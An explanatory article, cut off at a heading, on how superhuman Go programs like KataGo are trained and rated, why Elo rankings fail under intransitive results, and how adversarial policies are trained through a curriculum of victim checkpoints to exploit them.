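# Searching for strategies that beat the strongest game AIs, and whether game strength can be ranked

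## How game programs are trained and ranked

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go, and no human professional can match it in games without a handicap. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes a second program that beats KataGo in more than 97% of games but loses to a human amateur. If all players could be ranked in a single order of strength, the amateur would have to be stronger than KataGo, which is false. Understanding how all three results can be true requires some basics of Go, an outline of how such programs learn, and the arithmetic of ratings.

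### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid, and Black begins. Stones never move, and they leave the board only when captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy chain captures the whole chain. A lone stone in mid-board has four liberties, so it takes four enemy stones to capture it. A chain with one liberty left is "in atari" and can be captured in a single move, even if it has sixty stones.

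A group of stones is alive, or safe from capture, if it encloses two separate empty points, called "eyes". The opponent would have to fill both at once to capture the group, and a stone played into either eye has no liberties of its own. A group that cannot make two eyes, escape or capture its attackers is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. Some eyes are false, meaning they will not last when the opponent closes in. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer gives the usual rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four corner points around it. He adds that the rule fails for a cyclic group, whose stones form a ring.

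When two neighbouring groups of opposite colours both lack two eyes, they are in a capturing race. In simple cases, the number of liberties determines which group is captured. Sometimes neither side can attack without losing its own stones, so both groups survive. This is called seki, and the right move is to play elsewhere or pass.

Captures could also repeat forever in a ko, where one player takes a single stone and the other could immediately take back, restoring the earlier position. The basic ko rule forbids the immediate recapture, and the stricter superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The player who may not recapture usually makes a threat elsewhere and retakes the ko after the opponent answers, so a fight in one corner can depend on stones in the opposite corner.

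A player may pass instead of moving, and two passes in a row end the game. Scoring differs between countries. The British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules* describes two methods. Territory scoring, used in Japan, counts surrounded points plus prisoners. Area scoring counts surrounded points plus the points a player's own stones occupy. The two results rarely differ by more than a point. White receives a bonus, called komi, because Black moves first. It is often 7.5 points, and the half point rules out ties. The weaker player can take Black and start with two or more handicap stones on the board.

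At the end of a game, human players normally agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Programs mostly use the Tromp-Taylor rules, a short formal version of area scoring in which any stone that hasn't been captured still counts. The University of Alberta's *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained* gives an example on a six-point board, where Black wins by 3 if the last white stone stays and by 6 if the players agree that it is dead. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments under a slightly softened version, which removes enemy stones inside "pass-alive" groups. In the rules document of KataGo (2021), a group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited consecutive moves. Few groups in an ordinary game meet that standard by the time human players would stop.

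### Networks, search and self-play

For chess, programmers wrote down what makes a position good and combined this knowledge with very fast search. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, nobody managed this well enough for Go, so programs had to acquire the knowledge by machine learning. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from databases of games, while its successor AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then removed what was specific to Go and called the result AlphaZero. KataGo uses the same approach.

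The core is a neural network that takes a board position and returns two outputs. The policy is a probability for each possible move. The value is an estimate of how the game will end. The network can play on its own by choosing moves from its policy, but it plays far better with Monte Carlo tree search, a method of reading ahead that grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each round of search, a playout, starts from the current position and walks down the tree, at every step taking the move $c$ with the highest score. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the score that KataGo uses:

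$$\mathrm{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value of all positions examined so far below move $c$, $P(c)$ is the probability the policy assigns to $c$, $N(c)$ is the number of earlier playouts through $c$, and $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}$ is a constant equal to 1.1. When a playout reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds the position, evaluates it with the network and updates the averages along the path. After the last playout, the program favours the move with the most playouts.

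As an invented example of this balance, suppose that after 100 playouts the favourite move has $P = 0.6$, $V = 0.55$ and 99 playouts, and a rival has $P = 0.1$, $V = 0.50$ and one. The favourite scores about 0.62 and the rival 1.05, so the next playout goes to the rival. If the rival's average stays at 0.50, the search returns to the favourite after eight more playouts. But a move with a policy probability of 0.0001 gets a bonus of only about 0.001, and may never enter the tree.

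A program's number of visits is the number of positions it examines before each move. With one visit, the network plays "without search". More visits mean stronger play, and Wang and colleagues found that the gain in rating grows roughly with the logarithm of the visits for both strong and weak KataGo networks. But $P$ and $V$ come from the same network, so if it misjudges a whole family of positions, searching further helps only once the tree reaches positions that it judges correctly.

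Training turns this search into a teacher. The program plays both sides of a game, searching before every move, and stores for each position the search's distribution over moves, $\pi$, and the final result, $z$. Then it adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss, which for AlphaZero is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value output $v$ towards the actual result, the second pulls the policy output $\mathbf{p}$ towards the moves the search favoured, and the third keeps the weights small. The network plays better with search than without it, so it always learns from a player somewhat stronger than itself, and each improvement to the network also improves the next round of search. AlphaZero started from random moves. With 5,000 of Google's TPU chips generating games, it took eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo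 that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

Every position in the training data comes from a game the program played against itself. One advantage, as Wang and colleagues point out, is that self-play tends to find the easy exploits, which training then removes. But an opponent with very different habits can steer the game into positions that rarely occur in the data, and the training loss barely reflects how well the network plays them.

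### KataGo

David Wu wrote KataGo while working at the trading firm Jane Street, and named it after *kata*, martial-arts sequences that people practise without an opponent. His 2019 training run lasted 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs and produced 4.2 million games. The resulting program surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, using about 1.4 GPU-years compared with ELF OpenGo's 74 or so. Wu told Go Magic that DeepMind had deliberately kept its method plain, which left many easy improvements for others.

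Some of the improvements are specific to Go. The only information AlphaZero's network gets about a game's result is who won, which doesn't show which part of the board decided it. KataGo's network also predicts the final owner of every point and the final score, so an error about one corner produces a correction for that corner. A second change, global pooling, gives some layers a summary of the whole board, which should help with ko fights, for example. An ordinary convolutional layer combines only nearby points. Wu also varied the amount of search during self-play. A quarter of the moves got a full search (600 playouts at first, 1,000 later) and became training data for the policy. The rest got a quick search, which produced more finished games for training the value output. In runs of about two days each, removing any one of these three changes increased the training time needed to reach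 the same strength by a factor of between 1.37 and 1.65.

Since November 2020, volunteers have continued the training on their own hardware. By autumn 2026, KataGo's training site listed 958 networks and about 106 million training games from this run. In August 2026 the project began to switch its self-play from convolutional networks to transformers, the architecture behind language models. Each saved network is called a checkpoint, and anyone can download it. A checkpoint's name shows its size and how much it was trained. For example, b40c256-s11840935168-d2898845681 has 40 blocks of layers with 256 channels each and learned from about 2.9 billion rows of data. Wang and colleagues call this network "Latest", though many newer ones now exist.

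KataGo became the usual test case partly because it is openly available. An attacker can run a private copy for as many games as the budget allows, start with weak early checkpoints and work up to strong ones, and publish results that others can repeat on exactly the same opponent. DeepMind's AlphaZero programs, by contrast, are proprietary. Wang and colleagues also chose KataGo because it was the strongest public Go program and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems were vulnerable too.

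### Elo ratings

Go programs, like chess players, carry Elo ratings. The system gives each player one number, $R$, and predicts the score of A against B (the share of games A wins, with draws as half) from the difference alone:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 10/11, or ten wins for each loss. To get ratings from results one runs the formula backwards. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo in one of Wu's matches, a score of 0.5975, and

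$$R_A - R_B = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{0.5975}{0.4025} \approx 69$$

Wu reports this as 69 points, plus or minus 36. When there are many players, a program searches for the ratings that best fit all the games at once. Wu used about 21,000 games to place KataGo, ELF OpenGo and another program, Leela Zero, on one scale.

The system is convenient because it can predict matches that nobody has played. If A is 69 points above B, and B is 69 above C, then A is 138 above C and should score about 69% against C. This works only if one number per player is enough, which requires that a player's results depend on the opponent's strength and not their style. Ratings cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

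In their notes on past training runs, KataGo's developers caution that the ratings come mainly from games against earlier networks of the same run, and may not carry over exactly to other programs or even to other KataGo networks. A 400-point lead might not produce quite ten wins per loss in a direct match, though it would be close. On the training site, they say that the ratings may be mildly inflated because the networks play only each other, and that they use varied opponents "to avoid rock-paper-scissors". This is a partial remedy, because all these networks learned from much the same kind of game, and a weakness they share would barely show in the ratings.

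### How a program comes to count as superhuman

In this field, "superhuman" means stronger than the best human players in ordinary games. The first evidence came from matches. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 on even terms (The Korea Times, 2026). Winning four games in five corresponds to a lead of 240 Elo points, but five games are so few that the standard 95% interval for the underlying win rate runs from about 28% to 99%. ELF OpenGo later won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top thirty, so the same interval for its win rate starts at 83%.

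Professionals seldom play long series against programs, so claims about the strength of newer versions rely on ratings. Wang and colleagues linked the best human player to the "Latest" network through a chain of comparisons, using the scale of goratings.org, which rates professional players.

| Player | Estimated rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Best human (2022) | 3845 | goratings.org |
| ELF OpenGo prototype, 80,000 visits | 4245 | Assumed to win at least 90% against the best human |
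| ELF OpenGo final version, 80,000 visits | 4395 | 150 points above the prototype |
| KataGo's 2019 network, 80,000 visits | 4395 | Slightly ahead of ELF OpenGo at 1,600 visits |
| The same network, 1,600 visits | 3561 | 834 points lower, from the trend of rating against visits |
| "Latest", without search | 2738 | 27 wins in 3,200 games against the row above |
| "Latest", 512 visits | 4500 | 1,762 points above "Latest" without search |

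On these figures, "Latest" without search is a weak professional, and with 512 visits it is rated more than 600 points above the best human. A separate check supports the lower figure: on the Go server KGS, a nearly identical network without search ranked about level with a top-100 European player. But every link in the chain assumes transitivity, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. When they rated a copy of AlphaZero in a similar way, they got 3174, 3419 or 3813 depending on which older program they started from. Those ratings range from the top 300 humans to almost level with the best. Rough conversions between human rating systems probably explain part of that spread, and very large rating gaps are also hard to measure.

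The verdict on KataGo has support beyond the chain. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played it in a three-game match with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He lost the first game, won the next two, and said afterwards that even with two stones he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently.

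## When a ranking by strength exists, and when it fails

Strong players sometimes lose to weaker ones, so a ranking must be based on win probabilities rather than single games. Let $P_{ij}$ be player $i$'s expected score against player $j$ when they alternate colours. Player $i$ "beats" player $j$ if $P_{ij}$ is above 0.5. Whether a group of players can be ranked by strength depends only on the table of $P_{ij}$ values.

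### Transitive results and Elo's formula

The loosest useful condition on the table is weak stochastic transitivity. For any three players,

$$P_{ij} > 0.5 \ \text{ and } \ P_{jk} > 0.5 \ \Rightarrow \ P_{ik} > 0.5$$

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, call a game fully transitive if it meets this condition. Strong stochastic transitivity also restricts the margin:

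$$P_{ik} \geq \max(P_{ij}, P_{jk})$$

This amounts to requiring that if $i$ beats $j$, then $i$ does at least as well as $j$ against everyone else, which is the form used in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018). Elo's formula is stricter still, because it fixes the third probability exactly. The odds multiply:

$$\frac{P_{ik}}{1-P_{ik}} = \frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} \cdot \frac{P_{jk}}{1-P_{jk}}$$

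Suppose A beats B in 60% of games and B beats C in 70%. Weak transitivity requires A to beat C more than half the time, and strong transitivity requires at least 70%. Elo's formula requires about 78%, because it multiplies the odds from the first two pairings (1.5 × 2.33, or 3.5 to 1). Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so Bertrand and colleagues call games that fit this formula additive.

A correct ranking needs only weak transitivity. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (Vadori and Savani, 2023) proves that a game without ties is transitive exactly when every player can be given a score so that, in every pair, the player with the higher score beats the other. The scores need not show how often the higher-scored player wins.

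Elo ratings are also meant to predict how often one player beats another, and this can put players in the wrong order. In an example from Bertrand and colleagues, player 1 narrowly beats players 2 and 3, while player 2 almost always beats player 3. Player 1 belongs at the top because it beats both of the others. If the narrow wins are 55% and the lopsided one is 95%, player 1 scores 1.10 points per round (0.55 + 0.55) and player 2 scores 1.40 (0.45 + 0.95). *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that when all pairs play equally often, the best-fitting Elo ratings reproduce each player's total score. Player 2 is therefore rated about 77 points above player 1, which predicts that it scores 61% against player 1, when it actually scores 45%.

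This can't happen under strong transitivity, where a player $i$ that beats $j$ does at least as well as $j$ against all the others. Player $i$ then has the higher total, so counting wins gives the right order, as *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes for a broad class of models. The predicted percentages can still be poor. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives examples of transitive tables that Elo-type models fit badly.

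Bertrand and colleagues give each player two numbers, one for strength and one for consistency. A very consistent player more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. This fixes the three-player example, but Vadori and Savani found other transitive games in which the method gets the order wrong. Vadori and Savani's method shrinks the differences between narrow and crushing wins before fitting the ratings, so that the fit depends mostly on who wins. With enough shrinking, it provably recovers the order of any transitive game without ties. A bad Elo prediction is therefore weak evidence of a cycle, since the players may have a consistent order that Elo's formula fits badly.

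### Splitting the results into two parts

Balduzzi and colleagues' 2018 paper offers a way to measure how much of a results table a rating can explain. Convert each probability to log-odds, $A_{ij} = \log(P_{ij}/P_{ji})$, and give each of the $n$ players the average of their row:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} A_{ij}$$

Every entry then splits into a difference of ratings and a remainder:

$$A_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + C_{ij}$$

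The differences $r_i - r_j$ are the transitive part and the remainders $C_{ij}$ are the cyclic part. In the cyclic part, each player's gains against some opponents cancel its losses against others, so averaging over opponents removes it. The cyclic part is zero, and Elo's formula is exact, only if the log-odds around every loop of three players add up to zero. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to infinite sets of players, such as all possible settings of a neural network's weights.

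To illustrate the split with numbers chosen to resemble the KataGo results, suppose an adversary beats an engine in 97% of games, the engine beats an amateur in 99%, and the amateur beats the adversary in 99%. On the Elo scale, 99% corresponds to $400\log_{10}(99) \approx 798$ points and 97% to about 604. Counting a zero for each player against itself, the averages are $(798 - 604)/3 \approx 65$ for the engine, $(798 - 798)/3 = 0$ for the amateur, and $(604 - 798)/3 \approx -65$ for the adversary.

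| Match | Actual score | In Elo points | Transitive part | Cyclic part | Score predicted from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine v. amateur | 99% | +798 | +65 | +733 | 59% |
| Amateur v. adversary | 99% | +798 | +65 | +733 | 59% |
| Adversary v. engine | 97% | +604 | −130 | +733 | 32% |

(The one-point discrepancy in the last row is due to rounding.) Based on the ratings, the engine should beat the adversary about 68% of the time, but it wins only 3%. The cyclic part is the same in all three matches and is much larger than the transitive part, so these ratings are of little use for predicting who beats whom.

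Rating programs normally fit ratings to the results, so that each player's predicted total matches the actual one, rather than averaging log-odds. The totals here are 1.02, 1.00 and 0.98, so the fitted ratings are only about +5, 0 and −5, and the engine's predicted score against the adversary is 51%. The two methods give the same answer when Elo's formula holds, but here they differ by a factor of 14.

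The schedule matters even more. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that whenever results don't fit the additive formula, the long-run ratings depend on how often each pair plays. For any one schedule that connects all the players, the ratings still settle around a single set of values, so nothing looks wrong from the inside. Their proof uses schedules with just enough pairings to connect everyone, and in the example these put each player on top in turn:

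- If the engine and the adversary never meet, the engine is first, 798 points above the amateur and almost 1,600 above the adversary.
- If the amateur and the adversary never meet, the adversary is first, 604 points above the engine.
- If the engine and the amateur never meet, the amateur is first, 798 points above the adversary and about 1,400 above the engine.

A large cyclic part doesn't by itself prove that a cycle exists. Balduzzi and colleagues' "transitive part" is the additive part, and the cyclic part is whatever remains. The 55% and 95% example above has no cycle, yet its cyclic part is about 170 Elo points in every match. Finding a cycle requires checking who beats whom.

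The 2018 paper contains a real cycle, found in published results for seven versions of AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. A version of AlphaGo with only its value network beat a version with only its policy network in 70% of games. The policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo ratings fitted to all eight programs predicted two of these three winners incorrectly. Balduzzi and colleagues then gave each program a rating plus two further numbers that can represent a cycle. This model predicted all three winners correctly, with win rates of 72%, 98% and 55% respectively. Three numbers per program should fit the results more closely than one, but no single number per program could have predicted all three winners. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) describes several other models that allow cycles in a similar way.

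Whether a table of results shows a ranking by strength depends on which players it includes. Someone who has seen only rock and paper will conclude that paper is better. Balduzzi and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a player that looks dominated may belong to a cycle that is only partly visible, and that no finite set of players can rule this out without further assumptions about the game. For example, a table of KataGo networks could show a clear ranking until someone adds an adversary.

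### Why Go still has perfect play

Go does allow a further assumption, because both players see the whole board and every game ends. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, so there are at most $3^{361}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{172}$, board positions. Superko forbids repeating a position and two consecutive passes end the game, so every game must end.

One could therefore, in principle, work backwards from the end. One would first label every finished game as a win for Black or for White (with a half-point komi there are no draws). A position one move earlier is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a win for that player, and otherwise it is won for the opponent. Repeating this step, while taking account of the earlier positions that superko forbids repeating, would label every position, including the empty board. So one of the two colours can force a win from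 the start.

The calculation is far too large to carry out on a full board, but the argument shows that perfect play exists. A perfect player wins every game with the favoured colour, so if it alternates colours it scores at least half against any opponent, even if it loses with the other colour. Every member of a cycle loses to some other member, so cycles in Go can exist only among imperfect players. The adversary's wins prove that KataGo is imperfect, but they don't show how close to perfect it is in other kinds of positions. Vadori and Savani mention a hypothesis that real games are shaped like a spinning top, with many cycles at middling skill and few at the highest levels.

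In rock-paper-scissors, the players choose at the same time, without knowing each other's move, and every fixed choice loses to another one. The only safe strategy is to choose each option at random with probability 1/3, which breaks even on average against anyone. Poker and StarCraft also hide information from the players, and strong play in such games generally requires some randomness, while perfect play in Go requires none.

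### Best responses and exploitability

The worst case for a player can be expressed as a number. Let $\pi_1$ be the player's strategy as Black and $\pi_2$ its strategy as White, and let $J$ be Black's average result when a win counts +1 and a loss −1. The best response to $\pi_2$ is the Black strategy that does best against it:

$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi_2) = \arg\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2)$$

The best response to $\pi_1$ is the White strategy that makes $J$ as small as possible. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define exploitability by combining the two:

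$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}$$

A strategy's exploitability is the average result a worst-case opponent gets against it when playing half the games with each colour. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, exploitability ranges from 0 to 1. At 0 the strategy is a Nash equilibrium, and no opponent can do better than break even against it.

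An adversary that wins 97% of its games, with colours alternating, has an average result of 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, so its victim's exploitability is at least 0.94. It could be higher, because a better attack may exist. For the same reason, a failed attack sets no upper limit. An exact figure requires a search through every possible response. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that do this in under two minutes for five games with millions of distinct situations, including versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which the opponent's moves are hidden. Such a search is not feasible for Go on a full board.

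Exploitability is also a poor guide to ordinary results. In the illustrative example, the engine's exploitability is at least 0.94 and the amateur's at least 0.98, yet the engine beats the amateur 99 times in 100. An unexploitable player can also have mediocre results. If one colour wins Go under perfect play, a player could play perfectly with that colour and resign on move one with the other. Its exploitability would be zero, because no opponent could score more than half against it. But it would also score exactly half against beginners, and in a tournament full of amateurs it would finish far behind KataGo.

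Rock-paper-scissors shows the same thing without the resignations. Say the other players choose rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each. Choosing at random averages zero against them. Always choosing paper wins 60%, loses 20% and ties the rest, for an average of +0.4, although an opponent who noticed could win every game with scissors. An unexploitable strategy protects against the most dangerous opponent, but it may not win much from weak ones. The resigning player is possible in theory, but nobody would train a program to play like that, and Rudolph and colleagues observe that in complex games, programs with low exploitability tend to win reliably in practice.

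### Where self-play can go wrong

A self-play program meets a worst-case opponent only if it happens to become one. Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) reduce self-play to a single repeated step, in which training starts from the current player $v_t$ and looks for a new player $v_{t+1}$ that beats it. If the game is transitive, beating the latest version means beating all the earlier ones too, so strength keeps rising. If the game has cycles, every step can succeed without any overall improvement. For example, a program that always plays rock can learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, with each version beating the one before.

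The same paper tested self-play on two games with many cycles. In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas and tries to win the most areas. In Differentiable Lotto, players also distribute a limited resource. For the same amount of training, the final self-play program did worse than groups of players trained against mixtures of their predecessors. Part of the gap came from discarding old versions. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept every version, self-play did slightly better than two of the three other methods in Blotto, but it was still last in Lotto. They chose these games for their cycles, so the experiment doesn't show how often self-play cycles in Go.

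A program learning Go shouldn't keep cycling through the same strategies forever, because a fixed best strategy exists. If self-play visited every position and searched each one to the end of the game, it would be equivalent to the backwards calculation described above and would arrive at perfect play. Real programs visit a tiny fraction of the positions, and training does little to correct the network's misjudgements of the rest.

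Self-play makes the problem worse because both sides share the same error. Suppose a network rates a certain shape of group as safe when it is in danger. The side that owns the group won't defend it, and the side that could capture it won't attack. The game ends with the group still on the board, so the result seems to confirm the rating. An opponent that didn't share the error would attack the group.

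A program that stops finding improvements against itself is not necessarily hard to exploit. Self-play looks for something that beats the current version, using the same network and a limited search, whereas exploitability depends on everything that any opponent could do. Playing against older versions helps keep a program from forgetting how to beat them. Bertrand and colleagues recount that the researchers who trained a program for StarCraft II had it play all its predecessors for this reason. But predecessors that share the program's misjudgement won't expose it.

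### What the convergence proofs assume

Some methods provably approach unexploitable play in two-player zero-sum games. The oldest one Rudolph and colleagues review is fictitious play, from 1951. In each round, the learner computes a best response to the average of all its earlier strategies, then adds that response to the average. As the number of rounds grows, the exploitability of the average approaches zero.

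This process can be followed by hand in rock-paper-scissors. It starts with rock, and each later choice is the best response to the average of all earlier ones. When two responses are equally good, it takes the one not used in the previous round. The first ten choices are rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock, paper. With four rocks, three papers and three scissors, the average is already close to the safe mixture of one third each, and the best reply to it, paper, gains only 0.1 per game. The tenth choice alone is paper, which loses to scissors every time. The guarantee covers only the average, which one plays by picking one of the past choices at random before each game.

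Double oracle, a related method, finds the best mixture of the strategies found so far, then adds a best response to that mixture. It stops when no strategy can beat the mixture. A third method, counterfactual regret minimisation, tracks how much better each alternative would have done in every situation, and shifts probability towards the alternatives that would have done better. Here too, it is the average strategy that approaches equilibrium.

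KataGo's training doesn't meet these conditions. Its search improves on the network's moves but falls well short of a best response, which would have to find any attack that exists. The program people download is one saved network, not an average over all the earlier ones. Regret minimisation would also have to keep improving play in every situation, including those that self-play almost never reaches. The proofs therefore give no reason to expect KataGo to be unexploitable, although they don't show that its method must fail.

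Methods backed by proofs do not necessarily work better once neural networks are involved. A neural network can only approximate a best response, each approximation takes a full training run, and fictitious play and double oracle may need many of these runs. Rudolph and colleagues compared programs based on these ideas with ordinary policy-gradient methods, which play against themselves and raise the probability of moves that turned out well. Across 7,000 training runs on five games, the theory-based programs did not beat the ordinary methods. Careful tuning mattered. In particular, the ordinary methods may need more randomness in their play than is usual for problems without an opponent.

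That result weakens the case against self-play itself, since a method without a guarantee can still reach low exploitability. But the five games are small enough for a computer to check every response. Rudolph and colleagues point out that success in large games depends on playing well in a vast number of situations never visited in training. On a 19×19 board, training visits almost none of the possible situations.

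## How an adversary is trained to find a weakness

Nobody can compute an exact best response to KataGo, but a second neural network can learn an approximate one by playing many thousands of games against a frozen copy. Researchers first tried this method on simulated robots, then on board and card games.

### Simulated robots

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked programs that control humanoid robots in a physics simulator. The victims had learned by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it.

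Each adversary trained for only 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. It received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie, with nothing added for standing up or moving well.

The normal self-play blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The adversary stopped it in 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact.

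To find out why, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner, feeding it a fixed, typical starting position in place of its opponent's real one. Masking hurt the runner against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of games, but the masked runner won 99% of games against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner saw. The result also makes the two runners hard to rank, because which one does better depends on the blocker it faces.

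Unfamiliar behaviour alone isn't enough to confuse the runner. A blocker that moved at random and one that didn't move at all each won less than 1% of games, even though random opponents caused activity in the victims' networks almost as unusual as the adversaries did. Training must therefore have found particular postures that confuse it.

When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell to about 10%. They then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and this one won by lying in the runner's way and tripping it.

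### Best responses in board games

In 2022 Timbers, Bard and colleagues, in *Approximate Exploitability*, added tree search to the idea. Their program learns like AlphaZero, except that when its search reaches the opponent's turn, it looks up what that particular opponent would do. In card games, where the opponent's hand is hidden, it also works out how likely each hand is from the opponent's play so far.

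The researchers first tried the method on opponents with known weaknesses. Against a player that moves at random, it achieved between 90% and 100% of the best possible result in each of twelve games. For Go and the full version of the board game Scotland Yard, they assumed that a perfect response would always win. They then tried the method on a replica of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that the learned opponent won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

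Estimates of the replica's rating vary widely, so it may not have been superhuman at 800 visits. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on a proprietary program.

### The training loop for Go

Wang and colleagues combined the robot attack with AlphaZero-style training and used the result against KataGo. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Like any player, the adversary can only place stones or pass. KataGo, the victim, keeps the same weights throughout the attack.

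The attacker can give the victim's network any position and see its outputs, but cannot see its weights. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access. Anyone who can run a private copy of the victim has at least this much access. The adversaries in the robot attack had less, since they saw only the victim's actions.

Freezing the victim makes the problem much simpler. Let $T$ be the rule that determines the next state of the game from the current state $s$ and both players' actions. If the victim follows a fixed policy $\pi_v$, the adversary faces a new rule with the victim built into it:

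$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s)$$

Here $a_\alpha$ is the adversary's action and $a_v$ is the victim's, drawn from its policy. The formula is written for robots that move simultaneously. In Go, one step of the adversary's problem consists of its own move and the victim's reply, which bring the game to the adversary's next turn. The adversary can treat the victim as part of an environment that responds to each move in a fixed way. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and its optimal solution is a best response to the victim.

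An adversary trains against a fixed opponent, whereas in self-play the opponent changes with every update. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), on a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, says a compact network is enough for the attacker because its opponent is fixed. The same seems to hold in Go. Wang and colleagues' adversary has 6 blocks of 96 channels and its main victim has 40 blocks of 256, so evaluating a position takes the adversary about one forty-eighth as much computation.

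The training procedure, which Wang and colleagues call victim-play, runs as follows:

1. Give the adversary's network random weights, and choose a weak version of the victim as its first opponent.
2. Play games between the two. The victim chooses its moves as it normally would. The adversary chooses its moves with a modified tree search of 600 visits.
3. From each game, store only the positions where the adversary was to move, along with its search's distribution over moves and the final outcome.
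4. Adjust the adversary's weights to predict those distributions and outcomes, as in KataGo's own training.
5. Return to step 2. Once the adversary's win rate passes a set threshold, replace the victim with a stronger version.

Step 3 leaves out the victim's moves because a network trained on them would learn to imitate the victim. The games use boards from 7×7 to 19×19, with 35% of games on the full board. This is KataGo's default mixture.

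### Random weights and a curriculum

The adversary starts from random weights because gray-box access rules out copying the victim's, even though a copy would save a lot of training. Wang and colleagues also say that random weights encourage exploration. A copy of KataGo would already play good Go, so further training might only make it a somewhat better KataGo. A network trained from scratch may find strategies that no good player would consider.

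One side experiment shows that an adversary's starting weights can affect which weakness it finds. The adversary started from the weights of an early KataGo checkpoint and trained against a version of KataGo with an added rule that stops it from passing too early. It learned to set up sekis, where the right move is to pass but the new rule forbids it. It beat the modified KataGo this way but lost to the ordinary one. Another adversary trained against the same modified version from random weights and found a weakness that ordinary KataGo shares. Each setup was run only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

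Later attackers have had better starting points. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues usually took an adversary that already beat an older KataGo and trained it further against the new victim. When they wanted a different kind of attack, they started from an early checkpoint of that adversary, saved before it settled on its final strategy.

A network with random weights loses almost every game against a strong opponent, and if every game is a loss, the results don't show which moves were better. KataGo's extra training targets (the final score and the owner of each point) help because the network can learn from them even when it loses.

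The larger part of the solution is a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's public checkpoints make one easy to assemble. Wang and colleagues trained their first adversary against six of these checkpoints in turn, all playing without search. The first checkpoint came from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and the adversary moved on to the next each time its win rate passed 50%.

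The second adversary was trained in 28 stages. It first played eleven checkpoints of the victim without search, starting with a very early one whose network was the same size as its own. After that the victim stayed the same, but its search grew in steps from 2 visits to 131,072. Once the victim was using search, the adversary had to win 75% of games to advance.

Those last stages take a lot of computing power, because the victim's search runs for every move it makes. The second adversary played fewer than 2% as many games as KataGo had in training, but used about 14% as much computing power. The intermediate stages also seem necessary. Attacks that worked on the earliest checkpoint did poorly against much later ones, so an adversary that trained only on weak versions would have learned attacks that fail against the final version. Timbers and colleagues also increased their victim's search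 in steps, but they attacked a single version of its network.

### Searching with a model of the victim

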